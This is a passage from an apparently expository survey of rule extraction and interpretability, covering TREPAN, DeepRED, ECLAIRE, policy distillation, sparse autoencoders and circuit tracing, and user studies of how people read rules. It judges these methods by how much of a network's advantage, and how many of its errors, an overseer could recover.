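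This procedure does not favour the cases on which the network outperforms a simpler model. An algorithm designed for teaching might rank each node by how often the network is right and the learner is wrong on the cases at that node, but it would need the correct answers as well as the network's answers.

### How much of the network's lead survived

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters, recognising stretches of DNA that code for proteins, and classifying members of the US Congress from their votes. They compared it with C4.5 and with ID2-of-3, a tree learner that also uses m-of-n questions. They report accuracy and fidelity but not the share of the advantage recovered. The last column below gives that share, calculated from their averages with the better of the two conventional trees as the best readable model.

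| Task (examples) | Network | C4.5 | ID2-of-3 | TREPAN | TREPAN's fidelity | Advantage recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease (303) | 84.5% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 73% |
| Promoters (468) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 52% |
| Protein coding (20,000) | 94.1% | 90.3% | 90.9% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 16% |
| Voting (435) | 92.2% | 89.2% | 87.8% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 53% |

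Fidelity was a poor guide to how much of the network's lead in accuracy a TREPAN tree recovered. For protein coding, the network beat the better conventional tree by 3.2 percentage points and TREPAN beat that tree by 0.5, so TREPAN recovered about 16% of the lead despite a fidelity of 92.4%. The promoter and voting trees recovered almost the same share as each other, although their fidelities were ten points apart.

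TREPAN's trees were 2.7 points less accurate than the network on both heart disease and protein coding. That loss was modest compared with the network's 9.9-point lead on heart disease, but it was most of the 3.2-point lead on protein coding. Across the four tasks the loss was always between 1.4 and 3.0 points, so the share of the lead that the trees recovered depended mostly on how large the lead was. This might be encouraging for superhuman systems with very large leads over any readable model. But a tree of 15 questions will probably lose more as a system's knowledge gets more complicated, and we can't tell from four small tasks how fast that loss grows.

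A tree can also be right when it disagrees with the network. On a yes/no task, exactly one of them is right in each disagreement. The promoter tree disagreed with the network on 14.3% of cases and was 3.0 points less accurate overall, so the network alone was right on about 8.7% of all cases and the tree alone on about 5.7%. The tree was therefore right in about two out of five disagreements.

For heart disease, the lower bound from the previous section puts the accuracy of TREPAN's tree at 84.5% − 5.9% = 78.6% or higher, which beats both conventional trees. For the other three tasks, the bound is below the accuracy of the better conventional tree, so a researcher who knew only the network's accuracy and TREPAN's fidelity could not have ruled out that the extraction had lost the network's entire advantage over that tree.

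These shares are rough. On voting, TREPAN's gain of 1.6 points over C4.5 means it classified about seven more members of Congress correctly. On promoters, the difference between TREPAN and the conventional trees was not statistically significant, so the 52% could be partly due to chance. The protein-coding figure is the lowest of the four and probably the most reliable, because it is based on 20,000 examples. Craven and Shavlik also deliberately made the voting task harder by removing the vote on freezing physicians' fees from the features, and a different feature set might have given a different lead.

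Comparing networks only with decision trees may overstate the advantage of using an opaque model. Craven and Shavlik used cross-validation to choose the number of hidden units for each network, and zero was one of the options. A network without hidden units just adds up weighted inputs, much like a scorecard, and a person can arguably read it without any extraction.

Later work supports the direction of the result more than its size. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) extended TREPAN to groups of networks, to exchange-rate prediction and to a network that had learned to control elevators. Wherever networks were more accurate than conventional trees, the extracted trees were too. *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks* (Dancey, 2008) reports the same advantage for a related algorithm in tests on 16 data sets. Löfström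 and Johansson note that many studies have found extracted models to be more accurate than readable models trained directly on the data. Some of this agreement may come from selective publication, since people who develop extraction methods have little reason to publish on tasks where networks are no more accurate than readable models.

### Counting nodes instead of testing readers

TREPAN's result on protein coding looks better if the aim is brevity. The table gives the average number of questions in each tree, followed by the number of symbols, where an m-of-n question counts as n symbols.

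| Task | C4.5 | ID2-of-3 | TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 17.5 / 17.5 | 15.7 / 48.8 | 11.8 / 20.8 |
| Promoters | 11.2 / 11.2 | 12.6 / 47.5 | 9.2 / 23.8 |
| Protein coding | 155.0 / 155.0 | 66.0 / 455.3 | 10.0 / 36.0 |
| Voting | 20.1 / 20.1 | 19.2 / 77.3 | 11.2 / 20.8 |

On protein coding, TREPAN was slightly more accurate than C4.5 and used ten questions instead of 155. A person could plausibly memorise the shorter list but not the longer one, so the extraction made knowledge already captured by conventional trees much easier to teach. However, it recovered little of the knowledge unique to the network, which is what an overseer of a superhuman system needs.

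On the other tasks, whether the extracted trees are easier to understand depends on what is counted. For promoters, TREPAN's trees have fewer questions than C4.5's but twice as many symbols. Craven and Shavlik call comprehensibility "problematic to measure" and use these counts in its place. Towell and Shavlik also relied on counts, plus their own reading of the rules. They considered rules of this length within human limits, citing George Miller's 1956 paper on how many items people can hold in mind. Neither pair tested comprehension with readers, so "comprehensible" in these papers means "short". Experiments with people came later.

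### Lending, and why the field slowed

In *Using Neural Network Rule Extraction and Decision Tables for Credit-Risk Evaluation*, Baesens, Setiono and colleagues (2003) extracted rules from networks trained on three real credit-risk data sets so that credit managers could explain why a model classified an applicant as a good or bad risk. They also rewrote the rules as decision tables, which list combinations of conditions next to the resulting decision. A manager can use these tables to look up an applicant and check that no combination is missing or contradictory.

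A bank can use extracted rules for either of the two goals Zhou distinguished. It can make decisions with the rules and retire the network. If it instead keeps the network running and uses the rules only to justify decisions, some applicants will receive reasons that do not match how the network handled their applications.

Rule extraction did not become a standard tool despite applications like this. In a working paper, *Rule Extraction: Where Do We Go from Here?* (1999), Craven and Shavlik judged that after nearly a decade of active research the technology had not had the impact it should have. They thought this could change if researchers attended to several overlooked issues. In *Quo vadis?* (2010), Diederich, Tickle and Geva found that data-mining software still generally omitted rule extraction, which they blamed on a lack of evaluation techniques and larger benchmark data sets.

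Fading interest in neural networks probably also contributed to the decline in papers after the 1990s. El Mekkaoui and colleagues suggest it as a possible reason. Networks had never been common in data mining, and Craven and Shavlik (1997), in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, attributed this to long training times and incomprehensible models. Rule extraction addressed only the incomprehensibility, and it added another step to the work.

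Judging by the accuracy figures, another reason may be that extracted rules appealed mainly to people who needed both accuracy and a readable model, and often gave them only a small benefit. Someone who cared only about accuracy could use the network, and someone who only needed to read the model could grow a conventional tree in far less time. On voting, training a network and then running TREPAN added 1.6 points of accuracy and produced a tree with nine fewer questions. On heart disease it added 7.2 points, which seems well worth the effort, but a user couldn't know in advance which result to expect.

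## Benchmark results from deep networks, game-playing policies and transformers

Rules for a deep network's answers are easiest to state in terms of its last hidden layer. The units in that layer have no names, so an extraction algorithm has to work back through the other hidden layers to inputs that a person recognises. Zilke knew of no algorithm that had been explicitly tested on this task, and proposed one, DeepRED, in *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, a master's thesis at TU Darmstadt.

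### Merging rules layer by layer

DeepRED uses the tree learner C4.5 to describe each layer in terms of the one before it. One tree might yield the rule "if unit 3 is above 0.6 and unit 7 is below 0.2, answer yes". Further trees then describe when unit 3 is above 0.6, and so on back to the inputs. Finally, DeepRED merges the layers by substituting each description into the rules that use it.

DeepRED breaks down at the merging step. Suppose a rule has three conditions and each takes ten rules to express in the previous layer. Merging combines every choice of one rule per condition, which gives 1,000 rules. If each of those has nine conditions, substituting one more layer can turn each into a billion rules. DeepRED deletes contradictory rules, but it often runs out of memory before it can do so.

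Zilke ran 141 experiments with limits of 24 hours and 10 gigabytes of memory, and 46% of them hit a limit. Every memory failure happened during merging. On a network that reads handwritten digits from 784 pixels, only four of 21 runs finished. One of these produced rules with 120,426 conditions in total and a fidelity of 94%. A C4.5 tree fitted to the network's answers reached the same fidelity with eight conditions.

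DeepRED's best rules perfectly matched a network that checks whether an odd number of its eight inputs are on, while a single tree never did better than guessing. DeepRED needed 128 rules of eight conditions each, the minimum for plain if-then rules. Looking inside a network seems to help when its hidden layers compute intermediate steps that a tree learner cannot find from the inputs alone.

### Skipping the merge

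Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the merging step with an algorithm called ECLAIRE:

1. For each hidden layer, grow a tree that predicts the network's final answer directly from that layer, and turn the tree into rules.
2. Treat all the conditions of a rule as one yes/no question, and record the answer for every training example.
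3. Learn rules that predict this answer from the original inputs.
4. Pool the resulting rules from all layers and let them vote.

A rule with three conditions now needs one new set of rules instead of three sets whose sizes multiply, so the running time is polynomial. The table compares ECLAIRE with a variant of DeepRED that uses a newer tree learner, C5.0, and with a single C5.0 tree fitted to the network's outputs. Each cell gives the fidelity, number of rules, average number of conditions per rule and running time.

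| Data set | Single tree | DeepRED variant | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (artificial) | 53.0%; 1; 0; 0.2 s | 88.1%; 9,150; 4.8; 391 s | 91.4%; 87; 3.0; 4 s |
| Breast cancer subtype | 93.0%; 22; 3.3; 21 s | 92.3%; 4,141; 5.5; 329 s | 94.7%; 48; 2.8; 61 s |
| MAGIC (physics) | 85.4%; 58; 3.6; 3 s | 81.0%; 5,143; 5.4; 708 s | 87.4%; 396; 3.8; 58 s |
| MiniBooNE (physics) | 94.1%; 151; 6.0; 87 s | 86.4%; 263; 4.4; 3,983 s | 94.6%; 1,485; 5.8; 2,931 s |
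| Letter recognition | 60.3%; 468; 7.5; 5 s | 4.1%; 16,203; 10.1; 2,849 s | 55.7%; 1,219; 5.4; 473 s |

ECLAIRE clearly outperforms the DeepRED variant, but it improves little on the single tree except on the XOR task, which is designed to make simple trees fail. On MiniBooNE it used ten times as many rules as the tree and gained half a percentage point of fidelity. Each prediction is also decided by a vote among the rules, so a person applying them by hand would have to check all 1,485 and count the votes.

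ECLAIRE recovered widely varying shares of the network's advantage over a C5.0 tree trained directly on the data. The share was 89% for XOR, 64% for MAGIC and 44% for the breast cancer task, where the network scored 97.9%, the C5.0 tree 91.1% and ECLAIRE 94.1%. For letters it was negative, because ECLAIRE's rules (55.7%) were less accurate than the C5.0 tree (63.1%), while the network reached 95.0%. Letting ECLAIRE also use the raw inputs as a layer raised its accuracy on letters to 64.9%, which recovered 6% of the advantage.

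The MiniBooNE share is unknown because the published figures conflict. The network's reported accuracy is 97.9%, and the rules have 94.6% fidelity to it. By the accuracy bound in the theory section, the rules would then be at least 92.5% accurate, but their reported accuracy is 91.4%. The network's accuracy figure is probably a mistake.

### Exact rules and the cost of shortening them

*NN2Rules* converts a ReLU network into rules that always give the same answer as the network. Its test networks had only nine hidden units, six in one layer and three in the next, and took only categorical inputs. Even so, the exact rule list for predicting whether a person earns over $50,000 a year had 12,802 rules, whereas memorising every distinct high earner in the training data would take only 1,793 rules.

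Part of this length comes from the algorithm, which makes every rule fix the features in the same order so that it can combine rules quickly. A pattern that involves only a late feature therefore has to appear many times. Each rule can have at most one condition per feature, so at most nine for the income data. *NN2Rules* gives no running times.

A pruned list keeps only the rules that apply to at least one training example. The last column of the table below, calculated from the published accuracies, gives the share of the network's lead over an ordinary decision tree that the pruned list recovers.

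| Data set | Exact rules | Pruned rules | Fidelity of pruned rules | Fidelity on the network's errors | Advantage recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 73% |
| Contraception use | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% | 119% |
| Nursery admission | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% | 77% |
| Car acceptability | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% | 29% |

For income, 4% of the rules give a fidelity of 99.2%, and the other 12,249 add the last 0.8 points. Fidelity falls much faster for cars, where dropping 19 of the 182 rules lowers it by 5.5 points.

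On nursery admission and cars, the pruned rules matched the network on only about half of its errors, which for yes/no answers is no better than chance. These percentages are rough, since they are consistent with totals of only 32 and 13 errors. A plausible explanation is that a network tends to err where training examples are scarce, and pruning by training examples removes the rules for those regions. An overseer who learned the nursery list would predict the network's answers 98.5% of the time but fail to predict nearly half of its mistakes.

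### Too many inputs

Even a model with no hidden layers can be hard to describe with short rules if it has enough inputs. *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2021) extracted trees from logistic regressions, which add up weighted inputs. Each data set had between 1,682 and 190,991 inputs, such as Facebook likes, films watched and words in tweets. The trees had at most five levels, or 32 rules.

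Fidelity generally rose as trees grew from one level to five, though on some data sets it barely changed. The best tree for predicting which Flickr photos attract comments had a fidelity of 63.2%. Always answering "no" would do about as well, because the model answers "no" for roughly 63% of photos.

Ramon and colleagues then grouped inputs that tend to occur together and let the trees split on these groups. With 30 groups, fidelity on Flickr rose to 83.7%, and the average gain over nine data sets was six percentage points. Groups made by people were less useful. On one set of film-viewing records, trees reached 75.5% fidelity with individual films, 78.9% with ten groups learned from the data and 71.5% with 18 expert-made categories. Always giving the same answer would score about 72%. This is a problem for teaching people what the model has learned, because the concepts they already had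 described the model worst. Ramon and colleagues assumed that people would understand the learned groups, but left testing this to future work.

Another option is to train the network so that a small tree can describe it. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* penalises networks for having many non-zero weights and for units whose weights point in similar directions. On hospital readmissions, this raised the fidelity of extracted trees from 81% to 92%. A stronger penalty gave trees with 98% fidelity that used 16 questions on average. However, the trees extracted from ten networks trained this way, each from different random starting weights, all agreed on only 59% of test cases.

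### Which layers of an image network resist rules

In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Simon Odense and Artur d'Avila Garcez asked how well m-of-n rules can describe each layer of an image network in terms of the layer before it. They ranked a unit's inputs by weight and tried every m-of-n rule on the top input, the top two, and so on. For one unit in a network that classifies clothing, increasing the penalty on complexity shortened the rule from "5 of 13" to "3 of 4" and then to a single condition, but raised the error about fivefold.

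Their digit-reading networks had two convolutional layers, which scan the image for small patterns, then a layer of 128 densely connected units, then an output layer. The output layer was easy to describe. With a mild penalty, its rules were 98.7% accurate and could use as few as three of the 128 units. This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that never identified an image as a 7 would be right about 90% of the time. The dense layer was the hardest to describe. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suspect that many of its inputs matter too little individually to enter a rule but have a significant effect together.

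When the researchers first trained the early layers to compress and reconstruct images, the dense layer became easier to describe, but no rule, however complex, described the output layer accurately. They concluded that rule extraction may be impossible as a general way to explain a network's internal logic, though it is useful for some parts.

Their rules for the output layer also differed from the network on adversarial images. They altered 1,000 images so that the network misclassified every one, but the most complex rules still classified 376 correctly. The rules were more accurate than the network on these images, but an overseer relying on them would not learn how easily the network can be fooled.

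Short rules about a network's units help a person only if someone can name the units. Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020), in *ERIC*, extracted rules from VGG16, a standard image network, after training it to distinguish three kinds of road scene. They reduced each of the 512 pattern detectors in its last convolutional layer to on or off, extracted rules from these values, and named the detectors by looking at the ten images that activated each most strongly. For desert roads, forest roads and streets, 25 rules were 90.3% accurate on test images, against 94.7% for the network. For driveways, forest roads and streets, 33 rules were only 69.6% accurate, against 90.9% for the network.

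One rule classified a scene with a crowd and no grass as a street. A person would never rely on this, but it works for a network trained on only three kinds of scene. Knowing the rule would help an overseer guess where the network will fail. Some detectors were hard to name, and Townsend and colleagues labelled one "TreesMisc". When they extended the rules to earlier layers, accuracy fell and the program grew exponentially, much as DeepRED's did.

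### Trees that play games and control robots

A policy chooses a system's actions, and unlike a classifier's outputs, each action affects which situations come next. A tree that copies an expert network's games imperfectly therefore soon reaches situations that never came up in those games. The DAgger algorithm handles this by letting the tree play, recording the action the expert network would have chosen in each situation the tree reached, and training a new tree on all the data collected so far.

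Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, improved on DAgger with an algorithm called VIPER, which concentrates on situations where a mistake is costly. It weights each situation s by

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where V(s) is the future reward the expert expects from s and Q(s,a) is what it expects after taking action a there instead. In the game Pong, suppose the ball is far away and the expert expects 10 points if it plays on and 9.9 after the worst possible move. The weight is 0.1. If the ball is about to pass the paddle and the worst move leaves an expected 2 points, the weight is 8, so VIPER draws this situation 80 times as often when it grows the next tree.

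Bastani and colleagues also show why plain fidelity is a poor target. In a task they constructed, one policy earns no reward even though the share of situations in which it differs from the expert shrinks toward zero as the game gets longer. Another policy earns nearly the full reward while differing from the expert in a fixed share of situations.

VIPER's trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes, were about a tenth the size of DAgger's, and performed perfectly on Pong, a toy version of Pong and balancing a pole on a cart. For Pong, they received symbolic information about the game state instead of pixels, so they did not have to learn to interpret images. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees because software can check them. Using such software, they found a starting position from which the toy Pong tree would lose, and proved that it never loses if the paddle is slightly longer.

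*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that anyone can trace which rule led to a VIPER tree's action, but nobody could carry out a deep tree's computations themselves. Recent trees are no smaller. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) needed about 1,800 internal nodes per agent with trees capped at 15 levels, and about 4,200 with a cap of 20. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), trees with up to 1,024 leaves matched their teachers on most control tasks but fell well short on two simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2D.

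Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) tested what policies of a more readable size can do in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They produced about 40,000 policies, including trees of 4 to 128 nodes, weighted sums and tiny networks. Some solved Pong, where 20 numbers describe the state of the game, but none solved Seaquest, a submarine game that needs 180 numbers. The number of inputs was by far the best predictor of how long a good small policy takes to compute an action. Some relatively simple policies also solved HalfCheetah, perhaps because weighted sums suit smooth movement better than trees do.

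Copying a complex policy may also be the wrong way to get a small one. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) points out that a small tree trained to imitate a complex policy can perform poorly because it uses its limited capacity badly. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) likewise found that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size. Searching directly for a good small tree may therefore be better for a learner who only wants to play well, but an overseer who needs to predict the network still needs a model that imitates it.

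### Finding a vocabulary inside language models

Language models use a network design called the transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers and updates these lists layer by layer. Attention heads move information between tokens, and other units process each token separately. Rules about raw tokens would have the same problem as the Facebook likes on a far larger scale, so researchers first look for better concepts inside the model. Single units make poor concepts because one unit often responds to several unrelated things.

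A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a replacement vocabulary. It takes a list of activations x from inside the model, turns it into a much longer list of features f and tries to rebuild x from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

A common way to train it is to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt list and the second penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each token with only a few of its many features. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most and guess what it stands for. The tool also works on other transformers, such as protein models.

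*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with up to 34 million features. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and the rebuilt activations captured at least 65% of the variance of the originals. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reported a more informative measure, the effect on the model's behaviour. When activations in GPT-4 were replaced with versions rebuilt from 16 million features, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features therefore miss a substantial part of what made GPT-4 better than weaker models.

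Features also have to be described, and *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) automated this for single units. GPT-4 read texts marked with a unit's activations and wrote a short description. It then used only the description to predict the unit's activations on further text, and the description was scored on how closely the predictions tracked the real values. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 units in GPT-2 XL (about 0.3%) had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more. Researchers have since applied the same kind of test to sparse autoencoder features.

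An explanation can score well and still miss an exception. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) addresses this by describing features of attention layers in GPT-2 small with explicit rules of the form "if this word came earlier and the current word is that one, make this output more likely". Around 100 such rules describe most features well. But over a quarter of features, even in the first layer, also depend on a word being absent, and a few depend on counts. People who look only at texts that activate a feature tend to overlook such conditions. The SUBSET and M-of-N algorithms of 1993 already produced rules with both kinds of condition.

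Other researchers try to recover whole circuits, meaning the features or units involved in a behaviour and the connections between them. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the non-attention units of an 18-layer language model with readable features. The replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. This is far above chance, since a model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, but the replacement also reused the original's attention patterns, which the method does not explain. In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

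Circuits are easier to understand in models trained to be interpretable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained small language models with nearly all weights fixed at zero. The circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability. One circuit closes a quotation in computer code with the correct mark. It detects quotation marks, classifies each as single or double, and uses one attention head to copy the type of the opening mark to the end. Anyone can learn this whole procedure, but it performs a task that people can already do.

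### What has changed since the 1990s

The biggest change is in how features get their names. Towell and Shavlik could read their networks' hidden units because the units were named from textbook rules before training. Sparse autoencoders find features before anyone names them, so they can in principle find a concept that no textbook contains. Models have also grown from dozens of units to billions of weights, and researchers can now label millions of features by using one model to describe another.

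The shape of the trade-off has changed much less. The income rules of *NN2Rules* have the same long tail as Thrun's rules for a robot arm. Researchers still mostly measure readability without testing it on people. Kohler and colleagues, for example, used computing time and file size, though they checked that these roughly agree with earlier user studies.

It has become harder to measure how much of a model's advantage an extraction method recovers. For a credit or cancer data set, the natural baseline is an ordinary decision tree. No readable model writes passable text, so almost any partial reconstruction of a language model would recover a large share of its lead over a readable model, even if the reconstruction lost everything in the language model that people don't already know. A superhuman system has to be compared with human experts, and none of these benchmarks includes a fidelity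 figure for the cases where the experts and the system disagree.

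## Experiments on how well people read and use rules

Developers of extraction methods usually judge readability by counting rules and conditions. Other researchers have given people rules, trees and simple formulas and tested what they could do with them. Such experiments can measure whether people predict the model's answer, whether they reach the right answer themselves, and whether they feel they understand, and the results often differ between these measures.

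Predicting the model's answer differs from answering correctly only when the model is wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests explanations of a model that identifies birds, scores the two separately and also reports participants' confidence. With explanations from a method called IsoPartFormer, confidence averaged 2.95 on a four-point scale for correct answers and 2.32 for incorrect ones, so people had some sense of when they were wrong.

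### How well size predicts difficulty

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) ran one of the first direct tests in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*. They gave decision tables, trees and written rules about credit scoring to business students who had never used any of these formats. The students classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. With larger models, they answered more slowly, less accurately and less confidently. However, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) point out in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* that this relationship was weaker in parts of the study.

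Decision tables, the format that Baesens and colleagues had chosen for credit managers, gave the best results. A likely reason is that a table keeps each feature in a fixed place. Ming, Qu and Bertini (2018) observe in *RuleMatrix* that each written rule may mention different features, so readers lose time matching those features to the case. They add that other studies disagree about whether tables are best.

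A tree's total size includes branches that a reader never visits. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked 69 people questions about trees that sort animals into classes such as birds and reptiles. The trees had between 3 and 11 endpoints. How far down the tree a person had to go to answer mattered most. When people classified an animal, deeper questions took significantly longer to answer in 13 of 18 comparisons. More endpoints slowed people down only if the question was not trivial. Average path length therefore matters more than total size for someone who looks up single cases, though someone who has to memorise the tree must learn all of it.

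Accuracy also depended on the kind of question. Participants were right 98% of the time when classifying animals, 88% when asked which attributes would have to change for an animal to be in a different class, and 73% when asked to find an unusual property, such as a bird not flying.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, distinguished kinds of complexity that a single count combines. They wrote rules about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge, and varied one or two properties of the rules at a time.

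| Change to the rules | Effect on answer time |
|---|---|
| One more line | About 1 second longer |
| One more item in each conclusion | About 2 seconds longer |
| One more newly defined concept | About 6 seconds longer |
| One more repetition of each condition | No significant effect |

Lines and items had significant effects in only one of the two settings, while new concepts had a significant effect in both. A new concept here is a name that later rules can use for a combination of conditions. People answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the combination each time, even though this made the lines longer.

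This seems to count against explaining a network through a new vocabulary, such as learned groups of Facebook likes or the features of a sparse autoencoder, at least when people can't reuse the concepts they learn. Participants couldn't, because every question concerned a different alien. A person who studies one system for months might find new concepts well worth the effort of learning.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think this led people to answer harder questions more slowly instead of making more mistakes. They also excluded people who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of 900 recruits, so the experiment doesn't show how complexity affects people who struggle with rules. Accuracy did fall when participants had to work out whether a changed input would change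 the outcome, a harder type of question that overseers will often face. The drop fits Piltaver and colleagues' results.

### Trees built from familiar concepts

Trepan Reloaded is a version of Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN algorithm that favours splits on general concepts over specific ones, on the assumption that people know general concepts better. It uses an ontology, a formal map of the concepts in a field and how they relate, to determine which concepts are more general.

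Its developers trained networks on heart disease and loan decisions, extracted trees with both algorithms, and tested 63 volunteers without telling them which tree was which. The volunteers did better with the ontology on all three tasks:

| Task | TREPAN: correct, time | Trepan Reloaded: correct, time |
|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 87%, 43 s | 94%, 24 s |
| Judge a statement about the tree | 78%, 28 s | 90%, 21 s |
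| Say what a person could do to change the decision | 49%, 117 s | 67%, 58 s |

The two algorithms' trees were similar in size, so a size count would have missed most of this improvement. The developers considered the price small, because fidelity fell by only about one percentage point for heart disease and a tenth of a point for loans. The share of the network's advantage recovered gives a much worse impression. It can be calculated from the published accuracies, with an ordinary C4.5 tree as the readable baseline:

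| Data | Network | C4.5 | TREPAN | Trepan Reloaded | Advantage recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.7% | 82.0% | 86.0% | 82.8% | 32% falls to 7% |
| Loans | 86.0% | 80.5% | 82.4% | 80.9% | 35% falls to 7% |

These shares are rough, since the heart disease figures could reflect a difference of only three patients between the two extracted trees. Still, extraction seems to have lost most of what the network had learned beyond the C4.5 tree. One reason may be that an ontology contains only the concepts people put into it. The loan ontology had none for credit history or education, so Trepan Reloaded could not use either.

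The easier tree may still be better for a person working by hand. If reading errors are independent of the tree's own errors, a reader who applies the TREPAN tree correctly 87% of the time would diagnose about 77% of heart patients correctly. With the Trepan Reloaded tree, which readers apply correctly 94% of the time, the figure would be about 79%. For loans, the figure would rise from 74% to 77%. A description that loses knowledge can therefore still improve a reader's answers by reducing reading errors, but this benefit would disappear if a computer applied the tree.

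### Why longer rules can seem more plausible

People do not always prefer the shortest rule. Fürnkranz and colleagues showed online workers pairs of machine-learned rules, one short and one long, that covered similar numbers of cases, and the workers chose the rule that seemed more plausible. In one pair, the short rule had a single condition about a mushroom's odour, and the long rule had four conditions about its gills, stalk, ring and spores.

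In 1,002 judgments across four topics, people did not significantly prefer shorter rules on any topic. They preferred longer ones for mushrooms (a rank correlation of 0.37 between length and plausibility, where 1 would be a perfect match) and for the quality of life in cities (0.20). Length made no clear difference for traffic accidents or films.

Some of this preference comes from misreading "and". "He invited friends and colleagues" usually means both groups, so a reader may think an extra condition widens a rule when it narrows it. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the test with workers who had passed questions on the logical meaning of "and". The preference disappeared for cities and fell to 0.28 for mushrooms.

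Part of the remaining preference for longer rules may be sensible. "It has a trunk" is enough to tell an elephant from other animals, but a list that adds tusks, big ears and thick grey skin says more about what elephants are like. Fürnkranz and colleagues recount a 1993 report by Kononenko in which doctors rejected rules from a decision tree as too short and preferred a display of all the evidence for and against a diagnosis. Extra conditions might help an expert notice that a case is odd, but plausibility ratings can't confirm this because nobody in these experiments had to apply the rules.

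People also overlooked how much data supported a rule. In one pair of rules about films, the short rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52%) and the long one for 29 of 55 (53%). Workers who saw such figures found a rule more plausible when its percentage was higher, but not when it covered more films. This could mislead readers of extracted rules, since rule sets have a long tail of rules that each cover very few cases.

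### Predicting a model without catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a transparent model helps people use it well. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up weighted features. For some participants the model used two features (bathrooms and floor area), and for others it used eight. Some saw the weights, while others saw only the model's answer. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and on ordinary apartments all versions gave the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

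In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve new ones, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model best. A rough conversion of the published test statistics puts their lead over the other groups at about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. Seeing the weights helped only when the formula was short, since people who saw all eight weights predicted the model worse than those who saw none.

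Predicting the model's output better did not lead people to make better estimates. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, so copying it would have improved their estimates. People with the two-feature formula followed it no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs, although they reported slightly more confidence in it (a quarter of a point on a five-point scale). That difference did not reappear in the second experiment.

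The last two apartments were designed to expose a flaw in the model. It added $350,000 per bathroom and ignored whether the number of bathrooms made sense, so it overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who saw the weights corrected this error less than people who saw only the answer. The later experiments checked why:

| Experiment | Participants | Change in design | Did seeing the weights make people correct the error less? |
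|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, to match typical US prices | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated all prices before they met the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | Nobody had to predict the model; half the participants saw a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no with it |

The harm was modest, roughly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations where it occurred. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights distracted people from the odd layout. They also noticed that people with a black box wrongly expected the model to account for that layout, so their guesses of its prediction were too low. Each guess stayed on the screen and may have improved the person's own estimate by pulling it down towards a sensible price. These guesses can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared in the fourth experiment, where nobody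 guessed the model's prediction.

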